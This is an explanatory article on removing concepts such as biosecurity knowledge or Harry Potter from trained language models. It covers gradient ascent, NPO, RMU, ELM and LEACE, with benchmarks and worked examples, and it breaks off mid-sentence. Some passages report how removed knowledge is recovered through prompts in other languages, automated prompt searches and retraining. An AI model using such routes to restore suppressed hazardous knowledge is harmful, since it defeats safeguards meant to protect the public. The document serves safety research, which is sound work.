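# Removing concepts from neural networks, and how models' concept boundaries differ from human categories

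## What it means to remove a concept from a trained network

Machine unlearning aims to change a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some knowledge or ability. The field grew largely out of European privacy law, and for years it dealt mostly with individual records, such as one person's data in the training set of a classifier. Developers of language models and image generators now also want to remove much broader targets, such as a model's knowledge of virology or a comic-book character. Researchers call such a target a concept. People can name a concept in a word, but that word may not correspond to a part of the network that can be removed. Interest in unlearning has still grown quickly. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) found 810 preprints on the subject, more than half of them from 2024.

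### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Even a small language model has hundreds of millions of them. To process a text, the model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the lists with its own weights and passes the result on. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they differ from text to text while the weights stay fixed.

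Training sets a language model's weights by having it predict the next token in a text. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that did come next, its loss on that token is −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. An average loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were picking among ten equally likely tokens. Removing only a model's knowledge of biology should raise its loss on biology articles and leave its loss on opera articles unchanged.

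After each batch of text, the training algorithm works out which small change to each weight would have lowered the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly. The next batch may be about something else, but it changes the same weights again. By the end of training, a single document has slightly affected a very large number of weights, and each weight has been affected by a very large number of documents. The network therefore has no separate entry for a document that a developer could delete, as they could delete a customer's row from a database. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a developer can still treat the training data like a database by finding and deleting documents before training starts.

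### Three requests under one name

The word "unlearning" covers three requests that differ in what would count as success.

The narrowest request is to remove the influence of particular training examples. The classic reason is privacy. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to demand that companies delete their personal data. Many researchers think this right covers trained models as well as stored files, though Bogen and colleagues describe that reading as still up for debate. The request concerns what the model was trained on, so if the complaint is that a company used someone's data without consent, retraining without those data may answer it, even if the new model can still guess things about the person from data that other people agreed to share.

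Removing a fact is harder to define, because the fact may not appear in any single document. Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, which appears outright in the training data, from latent information, which a model can derive. Suppose one sentence in the data says that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another says that Susan's house is in Philadelphia. The model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, although no document says so. Similarly, a model may infer someone's health condition from an address, other public details and the records of similar people, even after that person's own records have been removed. Whether a fact has been removed therefore depends on what users can get out of the model, and deleting documents does not guarantee that they can no longer get the fact.

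The broadest request is to remove a whole subject. Bogen and colleagues call such subjects "higher-order concepts", with Spiderman, Marie Curie, gravity and Cubism as examples, and admit that the line between a complicated inference and a concept is somewhat arbitrary. Copyright disputes can begin with particular images by one artist and grow into a request to remove a subject, since a rights holder also objects to new pictures that look too much like the old ones. Requests to remove dangerous knowledge target the subject nearly from the start. Some data are themselves hazardous, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, but a model can also derive formulas for toxic molecules from high school chemistry, which few developers would want to remove.

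Most methods for generative models aim to make the unwanted output less likely, and may well leave the knowledge in the weights. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression. They treat it as a separate goal from removal and argue that achieving one does not achieve the other.

### The retrained model as a standard

Researchers usually define successful removal by comparison with a model that never saw the data to be removed. The original model is trained on a dataset D, which includes a forget set F of examples representing what should be removed. The ideal model is trained from scratch on D without F. An unlearning method starts from the original model and tries to approximate the ideal one with far less computation than retraining. The method is usually also given a retain set of examples representing what the model should keep.

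Retraining is expensive, often prohibitively so for today's largest models, because it discards everything the developer spent on the old one. As deletion requests keep arriving, a developer could collect them and retrain periodically, but that still means many runs, and privacy laws such as California's set deadlines for answering a request. A smaller complication is that two training runs on identical data can produce models with noticeably different outputs, so the ideal is a range of models, and a removal method can at best produce one within that range.

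The standard works best when the forget set has a clear boundary, as it does in the benchmark *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). The language model GPT-4 invented 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A model learns all of them in a final round of training, and an unlearning method then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because these authors appear nowhere else, the researchers can train a second model without the chosen ones and compare the two models directly. They also test the unlearned model on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world to see how much the unlearning damaged other knowledge.

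Maini and colleagues chose invented people partly because they doubted that the task makes sense for famous ones. They ask what it would mean to forget a former president or a pop star who appears throughout the training data. The same doubt applies to a subject, as when a developer wants to retrain an image model without Spiderman. If the developer leaves out only the copyrighted pictures, the data will still include people in Spiderman Halloween costumes. Leaving out comic books, spiders and everything red and blue might remove Spiderman, but it would also make the model useless for many other purposes. Bogen and colleagues, who use this example, call the choice between such options difficult, if not arbitrary. Until someone makes that choice, there is no retrained model to use for comparison.

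Choosing training data carefully does not guarantee that a concept will be absent from the model. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but the model still produces pictures that resemble him because the data include personal photographs from places like Disney World.

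### From a word to a set of documents

To remove a concept such as biology from a network, someone has to supply the removal method with a set of documents, a list of keywords or a classifier (a program that sorts documents into classes). The word "biology" is not enough, even though most people could say roughly what it covers.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to produce a language model that had learned from English Wikipedia (3.7 billion tokens) but knew no biology. They labelled each article with whichever of 64 topics scored highest on Wikipedia's own classifier. By this measure, biology makes up 3.7% of the tokens. The rule assigns a whole article to one topic even when it covers several. A hypothetical article on penicillin, for example, would have to cover a mould, a molecule and a treatment, so its scores for biology, chemistry and medicine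 might well be close. If medicine scored highest, the paragraphs on how bacteria build their cell walls would stay in the training data as medicine.

Shilov and colleagues expected this and drew the boundary of biology in two ways. Their weak filter leaves out only the articles labelled biology. Their strict filter also leaves out medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the topics most likely to contain biology. Each filter yields a properly retrained model, so each provides a "gold standard" for a different definition of biology. The strict filter removed more biology but did more harm to the model's knowledge of the three neighbouring topics. Knowledge that is close to the target in meaning but not part of it is called adjacent knowledge.

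The weak filter's result is more telling because the filter removed no articles labeled medicine, chemistry or environment, yet the model still ended with a higher loss on those topics than a model trained on everything. Some of what a network knows about medicine evidently comes from articles about biology, so even retraining to remove one subject can make a model worse at related ones. The experiment is modest. The models have 254 million weights, and the researchers measured loss, which they concede may not track what a model can do in practice.

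Hazardous biology is harder to separate from the rest of the training data than biology as a whole. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier from O'Brien and colleagues (2025) that catches 98% of the hazardous material, but more than half of what it flags is harmless, and using it removes over 8% of the training data.

Studies of removing dangerous knowledge often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the set, which has 3,668 questions in the published version. A successful removal lowers accuracy on these questions towards the 25% expected from random guessing while scores on general tests hold steady. The benchmark also provides documents for carrying out the removal, with biomedical papers for biosecurity and passages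 from the code-hosting site GitHub for cybersecurity.

WMDP covers the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because publishing truly dangerous questions would have defeated the benchmark's purpose. Li and colleagues describe a scale of hazard on which they want to remove a recipe for smallpox and keep the role of mitochondria in the cell. Expert-level virology lies in between, and the questions test that middle band. Removing virology to remove knowledge of bioweapons may be a sensible trade, but the two are different subjects, and a virologist would notice the loss. Li and colleagues warn that a developer who misspecifies the knowledge to remove will delete too little or too much. An early version of the unlearning method they published with the benchmark also used keywords, including "bioterrorism" and "penetration testing". They did not attempt to remove chemistry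 knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

Choices like these carry over into later work. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still takes WMDP's documents as its forget set and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as its retain set, so a 2024 decision about which documents to collect still determines what "biosecurity" means in new results. A lot of knowledge lies between the two sets, and Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) object in *RippleBench* that the usual evaluations do not measure it. They expect to find most of the collateral damage there, meaning the loss of knowledge that nobody meant to remove. For their purposes, they define a concept as whatever set of facts a yes-or-no classifier picks out, and they acknowledge that they "sidestep" the question of what a concept is.

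### Three boundaries

A concept boundary separates what belongs to a concept from what does not. Any attempt to remove a subject involves three such boundaries.

The intended boundary is the one in people's heads. It is usually vague at the edges, and people find some members of a category better examples than others, which psychologists call typicality. The data boundary is the one set by the forget set, the keywords or the classifier. It is sharp, since every document falls on one side or the other, and it can be wrong in ways that no person would be, as when cell walls count as medicine. The internal boundary, if there is one, separates the parts of the network used to process text about biology from the parts that are not.

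Better labels can reduce a mismatch between the intended boundary and the data boundary, but they may not fix a mismatch between the data boundary and the internal boundary. If the network uses the same internal mechanisms for virology and vaccines, even a perfect list of virology papers will not separate the two subjects inside it.

Researchers describe this machinery in terms of features. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that responds to some property of the input, for instance that the text is in French or that it mentions a disease. Networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. If so, there aren't enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and removing biology would take more than finding the biology neurons and switching them off. Superposition is possible because a space of thousands of dimensions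 contains an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another. In 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude, so each feature interferes only slightly with the other. This works well as long as few features are active at once.

A toy case shows how removing one feature can damage others. Three features are represented in a plane as arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. Projecting the plane onto the line perpendicular to the first arrow erases the first feature, but it also removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the other two and leaves them pointing in opposite directions. In a text with both of the remaining properties, they cancel, and the network detects neither. Overlaps in a real network are mostly far smaller, but they may not be random. If features for related subjects lie closer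 together than features for unrelated ones, erasing the biology feature would damage the medicine feature most and the opera feature very little.

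## Removing a subject by further training

Most removal methods train the finished model a little more, which can take far less computation than retraining it. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) used about one GPU-hour to remove the Harry Potter novels from the smallest Llama 2 model, which Meta had trained for more than 184,000 GPU-hours.

The developer supplies a new loss function, and the ordinary training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to lower it. The loss must represent the subject with something computable from the model and the texts, and methods differ in what they use.

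### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each token, −log p. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. To protect everything else, developers usually add the ordinary loss on a retain set:

loss = (average of −log p on the retain set) − λ · (average of −log p on the forget set)

The number λ sets how strongly the training raises the loss on the forget set. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) calls this combination gradient difference. In its plain form, the method can change every weight in the network and protects only the network's performance on the retain set.

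The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that gradient ascent is not the inverse of training, although the method is used in the hope that it will undo gradient descent. The model learned the forget set alongside other data, at many earlier values of its weights. Ascent takes new steps from the final weights.

Reversing the loss also damages the model's general language ability. Eldan and Russinovich found the method unpromising for the Harry Potter books, and they explain why with a sentence in which Harry says "Hello. My name is". If the next word is "Harry", lowering its probability mostly weakens the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is". The model predicts most words in a novel from general patterns of English and only a few from details of the story.

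Even when training lowers the probability of the right word, the knowledge may survive. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model gives almost all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Repeatedly lowering the probability of "Ron" would eventually make "Hermione" the most likely answer. The survey raises a similar concern that training may redistribute knowledge without removing it, even when the removal looks successful on standard measures.

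Gradient ascent therefore treats every token in the forget set as part of the concept. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) introduced weighted gradient ascent, which narrows the concept by giving the tokens different weights. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses a form that multiplies each forget token's −log p in the loss above by p^α, where α is a constant that the developer chooses. With α = 1, a token predicted with probability 0.9 gets ninety times the weight of one predicted with probability 0.01. Training therefore acts first on the tokens the model predicts best and gives little weight to those it no longer predicts well.

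This weighting defines the concept as the tokens that the model predicts well, even if they aren't specific to biology. In an article on cell division, the model may well assign a higher probability to "of" in "a pair of chromosomes" than to "chromosomes". The weighting doesn't distinguish ordinary words from biological terms, so the retain set has to preserve the model's ability to predict "of".

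### Negative preference optimization

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because −log p has no upper limit and training can always raise it by making an already improbable answer more improbable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested it on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and saw what they call catastrophic collapse. The model's other abilities soon fell to zero, and it wrote gibberish.

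The removal itself also got worse. Zhang and colleagues measured it against a model retrained without the chosen authors, which answers questions about them with fluent guesses. When they removed two of the 200 authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step and then moved away from it. They found no pattern that would tell a developer when to stop.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO uses rejected answers only, and takes them from the forget set. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to such an answer and p₀ the probability that the original model gave it. The loss on the forget set is

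loss = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

and developers usually add the ordinary loss on a retain set. As in gradient ascent, all the weights may change. The developer chooses the positive constant β, and as β shrinks towards zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Unlike the loss of gradient ascent, this one cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

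This weight is 1 at the start, when p = p₀, and approaches 0 as the answer becomes much less likely than it was.

A toy model with one adjustable score, z, illustrates the difference between gradient ascent and NPO. The model gives the unwanted answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The score starts at 0, so p₀ = 0.5, and β and the step size are both 1. Each step of gradient ascent lowers z by 1 − p, and each step of NPO lowers it by w(1 − p), so both methods lower z by 0.5 on the first step. Once p has fallen to 0.01, gradient ascent lowers z by 0.99 per step, about twice as much as at the start, although the model now hardly ever gives the unwanted answer. NPO lowers z by only about 0.04, because w has fallen to 0.02/0.51.

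| Steps | Score under gradient ascent | Probability | Score under NPO | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −8.6 | 0.0002 | −3.3 | 0.035 |
| 100 | −98.6 | about 10⁻⁴³ | −5.9 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000 | −998.6 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ | −8.3 | 0.00025 |

In the toy model, gradient ascent moves the score further in ten steps than NPO does in a thousand. The toy model has no other abilities to damage, but a real network uses the same weights for other texts, and its performance on them worsens as the score keeps moving. Zhang and colleagues prove a matching result for a simple classifier whose forget examples have little in common. The classifier's distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

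On TOFU, with a Llama 2 model, NPO plus a retain term was the only method tested that could remove 20 of the 200 authors and keep most of the model's other abilities. Removal counted as successful if a statistical test found no clear difference (a p-value above 0.05) between the unlearned model and the retrained one. With a much heavier retain term, NPO met that criterion even for 180 authors.

A moderate retain term unexpectedly improved the removal as well as protecting the model's other knowledge. The term may preserve the form of an answer while NPO changes the facts. The model then gives fluent but wrong answers about the removed authors, much as a model never trained on them would.

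TOFU is an easy case, though, because the model was trained on the authors only in its last round of training, and little else in the model could depend on them. NPO also does little to define a subject. In place of a definition, it uses the set of answers whose probability under the model is still about the same as before. Comparing p with p₀ shows when to stop lowering an answer's probability, but not which words in that answer belong to virology.

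### "Who's Harry Potter" and what came after

Gradient ascent makes an answer less likely but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) therefore mixes safe answers into gradient ascent. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich had used a different method in an early and much-cited attempt to remove a whole subject. Instead of using gradient ascent, they estimated what a model that had never read the Harry Potter books would predict for every token in them, then trained Llama 2 to predict that.

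They combined two ways of making the estimate. They first trained a copy of the model further on the novels and on synthetic discussions of them, 3.1 million tokens in all. This reinforced copy brings up Harry Potter with hardly any prompting, and completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. Any token whose score rises in the copy is probably specific to the books, so they marked it down:

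generic score = original score − α · max(0, reinforced score − original score), with α = 5

They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books and suggest generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They ran the original model on the text with the replacements in place and used its predictions as the original scores in the formula. The most likely generic token at each position became the training target for the unaltered text. In effect, this defined the concept as the listed expressions plus any tokens that further training on the books makes more likely.

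GPT-4 scored the model's familiarity with Harry Potter from its completions of 300 prompts. About 120 training steps lowered that score from 0.290 to 0.007. The model's score fell by no more than 2.6 points on any general benchmark, even though the method has no retain set. In the new model's output, Harry Potter's best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. Eldan and Russinovich found some leaks, including the wizarding insult "Mudblood", and released the model so that others could look for more.

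Other researchers found many flaws in the removal. A follow-up, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), argues that removing Harry Potter from an LLM is harder than reported. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model, when asked in Russian who Harry Potter was, named him as a character from J.K. Rowling's novels. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) records inconsistent answers in English. In one, the model denied that the book series exists, and in another it said only that Rowling did not write it.

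*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) tested the model with multiple-choice questions about the Harry Potter books. The original Llama 2 got 66.4% right and the treated model 58.6%, where guessing would give 25%. The treated model could still recognise most of what the original could, although it had nearly stopped producing it in the original tests, which looks much more like suppression than removal. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) has since automated the search for prompts that recover the books' content, and applies it to models treated with gradient ascent and NPO as well.

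Eldan and Russinovich had warned that testing with prompts might miss knowledge that a more determined attacker could extract. They also doubted that the method would work as well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names and more abstract ideas. A virology textbook shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of biology, so a list like theirs would be much harder to make.

### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

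A method can also define its target inside the network, before the model produces any prediction. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark, takes a forget set, a retain set and a frozen copy of the original model. For one chosen layer, let h(x) be the activations that the changing model computes on a text x, and h₀(x) those of the frozen copy. The loss is

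loss = (average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² on the forget set) + α · (average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on the retain set)

Here u is a random direction, c sets how large the new activations should be, and ‖ ‖² is a squared distance. On text about bioweapons, the training moves the layer's output towards a pattern unrelated to the text, so the later layers receive little useful information. On retain text, it keeps the same layer's output close to the original.

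The training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. Within these layers, according to Wybitul and colleagues, it updates only the weights of the MLP, the part that processes each token separately. Limiting the updates saves enough memory that Li and colleagues could use the method on a model with 34 billion parameters.

In tests by Gandikota and colleagues, RMU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 64.4% to 30.5%, and on its cybersecurity questions from 44.3% to 27.3%. The model lost only one point on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but it tends to write gibberish when a question is about a targeted subject.

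RMU in effect defines the concept as whatever produces activations like those of the forget documents at one layer. The loss treats a paper's acknowledgements the same way as its sentences on reverse genetics. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations without regard to which of them the target concept shares with harmless knowledge.

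The retain set gives the least protection to harmless knowledge close to the removed subject. Li and colleagues found that an early version of their method kept college biology but removed introductory virology. They had used Wikipedia articles as the retain set, and these contain little about the boundary between virology and bioweapons. They had also collected retain texts from biology and computing, but the method worked better without them, apparently because training on texts so close to the target restored some of the removed knowledge. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) later found in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* that gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all leave gaps in harmless knowledge that standard tests miss.

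Li and colleagues' early version compared the model's activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" with those for the same sentence about an expert, then moved its activations along the difference rather than in a random direction. The published method dropped these prompts, but the idea behind them came back in another form.

### Erasure of Language Memory

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), by Gandikota and colleagues, uses the model's own judgement to draw the boundary of a subject. A language model is also a classifier, although nobody trains it as one. After the words "Here is a text about biology", a chapter from a biology textbook is a likelier continuation than a report on finance. Bayes' rule turns this around:

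P(label | text) = P(text | label) · P(label) / P(text)

If the model assigns a text a higher probability when the label comes before it, the model in effect classifies the text as biology. The larger the increase, the stronger the classification.

ELM uses two labels, which might read "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons" and "This text is written by a novice with no knowledge of bioweapons". For each position in the forget set, the frozen original model predicts the next token without a label, then as the expert, then as the novice. ELM combines the three predictions into a target:

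target(token) ∝ p₀(token) · [p₀(token | novice) / p₀(token | expert)]^η

The training then moves the model's ordinary, unlabelled predictions towards this target. The exponent η sets the strength.

Suppose the original model gives a technical term probability 0.5, a plain word 0.3 and a comma 0.2. As the expert, it gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and as the novice 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With η = 1, the target probabilities are about 0.06, 0.79 and 0.15. The comma's probability falls slightly only because the probabilities must add up to one. This addresses the "my name is" problem, since the method doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of a word that expert and novice would use equally often.

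The published setting, η = 500 in Gandikota and colleagues' work, is much harsher. By the formula, if a token is just 1% more likely under the novice than under the expert, its probability is multiplied by about 145 relative to that of a neutral token. Few tokens remain neutral, and nearly all of the target probability goes to the token most typical of the novice. The researchers suspect that this change to the probabilities is sometimes too aggressive, because the model's text about the target subject can lack coherence.

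The full loss has three parts:

loss = λ₁ · erase + λ₂ · retain + λ₃ · fluency

The erase term measures the mismatch between the model's predictions and the target on the forget set. The retain term does the same on other texts, with the original model's predictions as the target. For the fluency term, the researchers insert a line that calls the concept harmful and suggests a change of topic, then generate continuations from the modified probabilities and train the model to write them. Smaller models need the fluency term to keep their output readable, but Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3-70B did about as well without it.

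ELM keeps the original weights fixed and trains low-rank adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to each selected weight matrix. Gandikota and colleagues chose a rank of 4, so adapting a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries means training 32,768 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. On Zephyr-7B, they placed the adapters in layers 4 to 7. The model scored 56.6% on MMLU with the adapters, but 45.2% when they retrained those layers without the low-rank limit, so keeping the change small helps preserve the model's general knowledge.

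| Model | Method | Biosecurity (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | Perplexity of its text on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | None | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
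| Llama3-70B | None | 82.4 | 54.8 | 77.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama3-70B | ELM | 33.7 | 28.2 | 75.2 | 4.8 |

ELM brings all three models close to chance on the target subject, but it is less certain that it removes the subject better than RMU does. The two methods perform about equally well on Zephyr-7B, where Gandikota and colleagues tested the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. ELM does much better on Llama3-8B-Instruct, but Gandikota and colleagues tuned RMU themselves for that comparison, on the related base model, and better settings might narrow the gap.

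Both methods slightly lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the parts of MMLU that cover nearby subjects, though ELM lowered it less. Gandikota and colleagues list damage to adjacent concepts among ELM's limitations, and expect the most trouble where subjects are closely connected.

Gandikota and colleagues measure fluency by letting each model write freely in response to WMDP questions and computing the perplexity that a separate model, Llama3.1-8B, assigns to the text. By this measure, ELM's text is far more readable than RMU's on Zephyr-7B, but it scores worse on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Predictable text also scores well even when it is nonsense. In one control, the researchers replaced ELM's targets with random ones, and the model answered a question about viruses with "crefactor, 2 crefactor, 3 crefactor" and so on, yet it scored 9.5, better than ELM.

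In practice, a model trained with ELM gives answers that are grammatical but often strange. Its answer to a question about an Epstein–Barr virus protein turned to computer viruses and the video game Duke Nukem. Another answer, about the genomes of alphaviruses, included "This sounds too dangerous to pursue". A model that had never been trained on virology would be unlikely to produce that remark. The remark comes from the line about harmful concepts in the fluency training, but the model must still detect the subject to produce it in the right place. ELM does more than teach evasion, however. Gandikota and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the model's activations, and these did little better than chance at every layer.

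Their other controls give an idea of how much the model's own judgement contributes. With a random target in the erase term, biosecurity accuracy on Zephyr-7B stayed at 57.9%, so the model's judgement matters a great deal for biology. But cybersecurity accuracy still fell to 28.7%, almost as low as with full ELM. Without the retain term, the MMLU score dropped to 23.6%, no better than guessing. The model's judgement determines what changes within the forget texts, but training on other texts is needed to keep that change from spreading. People still choose the forget texts and write the labels.

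ELM lowered Llama 2's accuracy on the Harry Potter multiple-choice questions to 38.3%, a lower score than in the original experiment. RMU lowered it to 51.0%. ELM's result is still well above guessing, so the model can recognise part of the story.

The removal is also partly reversible. When Gandikota and colleagues retrained the ELM version of Zephyr-7B on the forget set, its biosecurity accuracy rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, recovering about a third of what it had lost. Cybersecurity accuracy rose by only two points. The knowledge may have survived in the weights, or the model may have learned it again from the retraining texts, which contain it.

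### Weight divergence regularization

If knowledge comes back because the weights have barely moved, a developer can try moving them further. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) proposed weight divergence regularization for unlearning that resists this kind of tampering. Wybitul and colleagues give the loss as

loss = (average of −log p on the retain set) − λ · √(average squared change in the weights)

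The training can change all the weights, and it moves them as far as it can from their original values while the model still predicts the retain texts.

The forget set does not appear in the loss. The model loses its knowledge of biology because nothing preserves it while the weights change. Wybitul and colleagues use biology articles only to decide when to stop training, which they do once the model predicts the articles slightly worse than a model trained without biology would. They regard any further increase in loss on those articles as general damage. In their small models, the method raised the loss on retained text by roughly a hundred times as much as RMU did.

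Under weight divergence regularization, the concept to be removed is whatever the retain set leaves out. If the retain texts contain no opera, the model may lose its knowledge of opera along with its knowledge of biology.

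## Removing directions, features and parameters inside the model

With the loss functions in the previous section, the training algorithm determines which weights change. A developer can also pick a target inside the network and remove it. The target may be a direction in the activations, a feature found by a second network, or a single vector in the weights. These methods test more directly whether a subject is a removable part, since each requires the subject to have a location in the network.

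### Projecting out a direction

Suppose one direction in a layer's activations signals that a text is about biology. A developer can estimate it by training a linear classifier to separate biology from other texts and taking the classifier's weights, or by subtracting the average activations of one group from those of the other. Call the direction u, scaled to length 1, and let h be the activations for one token. The dot product u·h measures how far h reaches along u, and projection subtracts exactly that much:

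h′ = h − (u·h)u

The result has no component along u, because u·h′ = u·h − u·h = 0. The part of h at right angles to u is unchanged.

The direction for a neighbouring subject may not be at right angles to u, in which case removing u weakens that subject too. Let v be the direction for medicine, also of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6 to u. Projection turns v into v − 0.6u, which has length √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so medicine loses a fifth of its length even though it was not the target. If a later layer detects medicine with the dot product v·h, its signal for h = v falls from 1 to v·(v − 0.6u) = 0.64, while its weights are still set for the original strength.

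| Cosine between the neighbour and u | Length left | Signal left along the neighbour's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

This is the simplest case in which removing one concept also removes part of another. The direction for an unrelated subject is almost at right angles to u, so it would barely change.

### LEACE

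Projecting out a single direction often fails to hide a concept, because other directions also contain information about it. An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a classifier, projects out its direction, and repeats the process on what remains. *LEACE* (2023) tested INLP on part-of-speech labels in the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common label. The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure (also called LEACE), hid the labels from every linear classifier by removing 17 dimensions.

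The method relies on the theorem that no linear classifier can do better than giving every text the same answer if, and only if, all the classes have the same average activations. A linear classifier's average score over the biology texts is the score it would give to their average activations. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss such as −log p can't be lower than the loss at that average score. If biology texts and other texts have the same average activations, a constant answer already reaches this lower limit.

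LEACE therefore only has to bring the averages together. Among all linear maps with a constant shift that do so, it picks the one with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. For a concept with two classes, its general formula reduces to

h′ = h − d · [d·S⁻¹(h − m)] / [d·S⁻¹d]

where d is the difference between the two class averages, m is the overall average, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable, this is ordinary projection along d plus a constant.

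When the coordinates are correlated, LEACE preserves more than ordinary projection does. Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and biology texts differ from the rest, on average, only in the first. Ordinary projection sets the first coordinate to zero, a mean squared change of 1. LEACE sets it to half the second coordinate, which is the best linear estimate of the first from the second, and the mean squared change is 0.75.

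In one test, LEACE removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict the person's gender no better than guessing, while their accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE was also used to remove parts of speech from the input to every layer of several larger models. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The loss of Pythia 6.9B rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 a model would get from token frequencies alone. LEACE changes the representations as little as a linear method can, but the loss still rose sharply because a language model uses the difference between nouns and verbs in almost every prediction.

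### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers only linear classifiers. Suppose that, along some direction, half of the biology texts have the value −1 and half have +1, while all other texts have 0. Both groups average 0, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant answer, but a classifier that squares the value separates them perfectly. The later layers of a network are nonlinear, so they could do something similar. The LEACE researchers doubt that anyone can block every nonlinear classifier without wrecking the activations, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

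*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help rank texts by whether they contain a concept, even when texts with and without it have the same average score. For example, nine in ten biology texts might score −1 and the tenth +9, while every other text scores 0. Both groups then average 0, but a randomly chosen biology text scores lower than a randomly chosen other text nine times out of ten. Equal averages over all texts can also hide differences within groups. After LEACE, biographies of men and women might have the same average score overall, but the men's might average higher among nurses and lower among surgeons.

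A classifier's failure to detect a concept also doesn't prove that the network has lost it. *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, an undated web page about a small project, describes applying INLP to an image model trained to recognise combinations of layout, shape and stroke. Classifiers got worse at detecting the removed property, but the model's own accuracy on the combinations stayed high.

The most serious limitation of LEACE for removing a subject is that it erases only a label. A model with no linear signal for "this is biology" may still complete a sentence about mitochondria correctly, because LEACE changes activations and leaves the stored facts in the weights. Gender and part of speech also apply to nearly every text in their datasets, unlike virology. The LEACE paper calls for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech.

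### Clamping features

A sparse autoencoder offers a developer a ready-made list of candidate directions. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum

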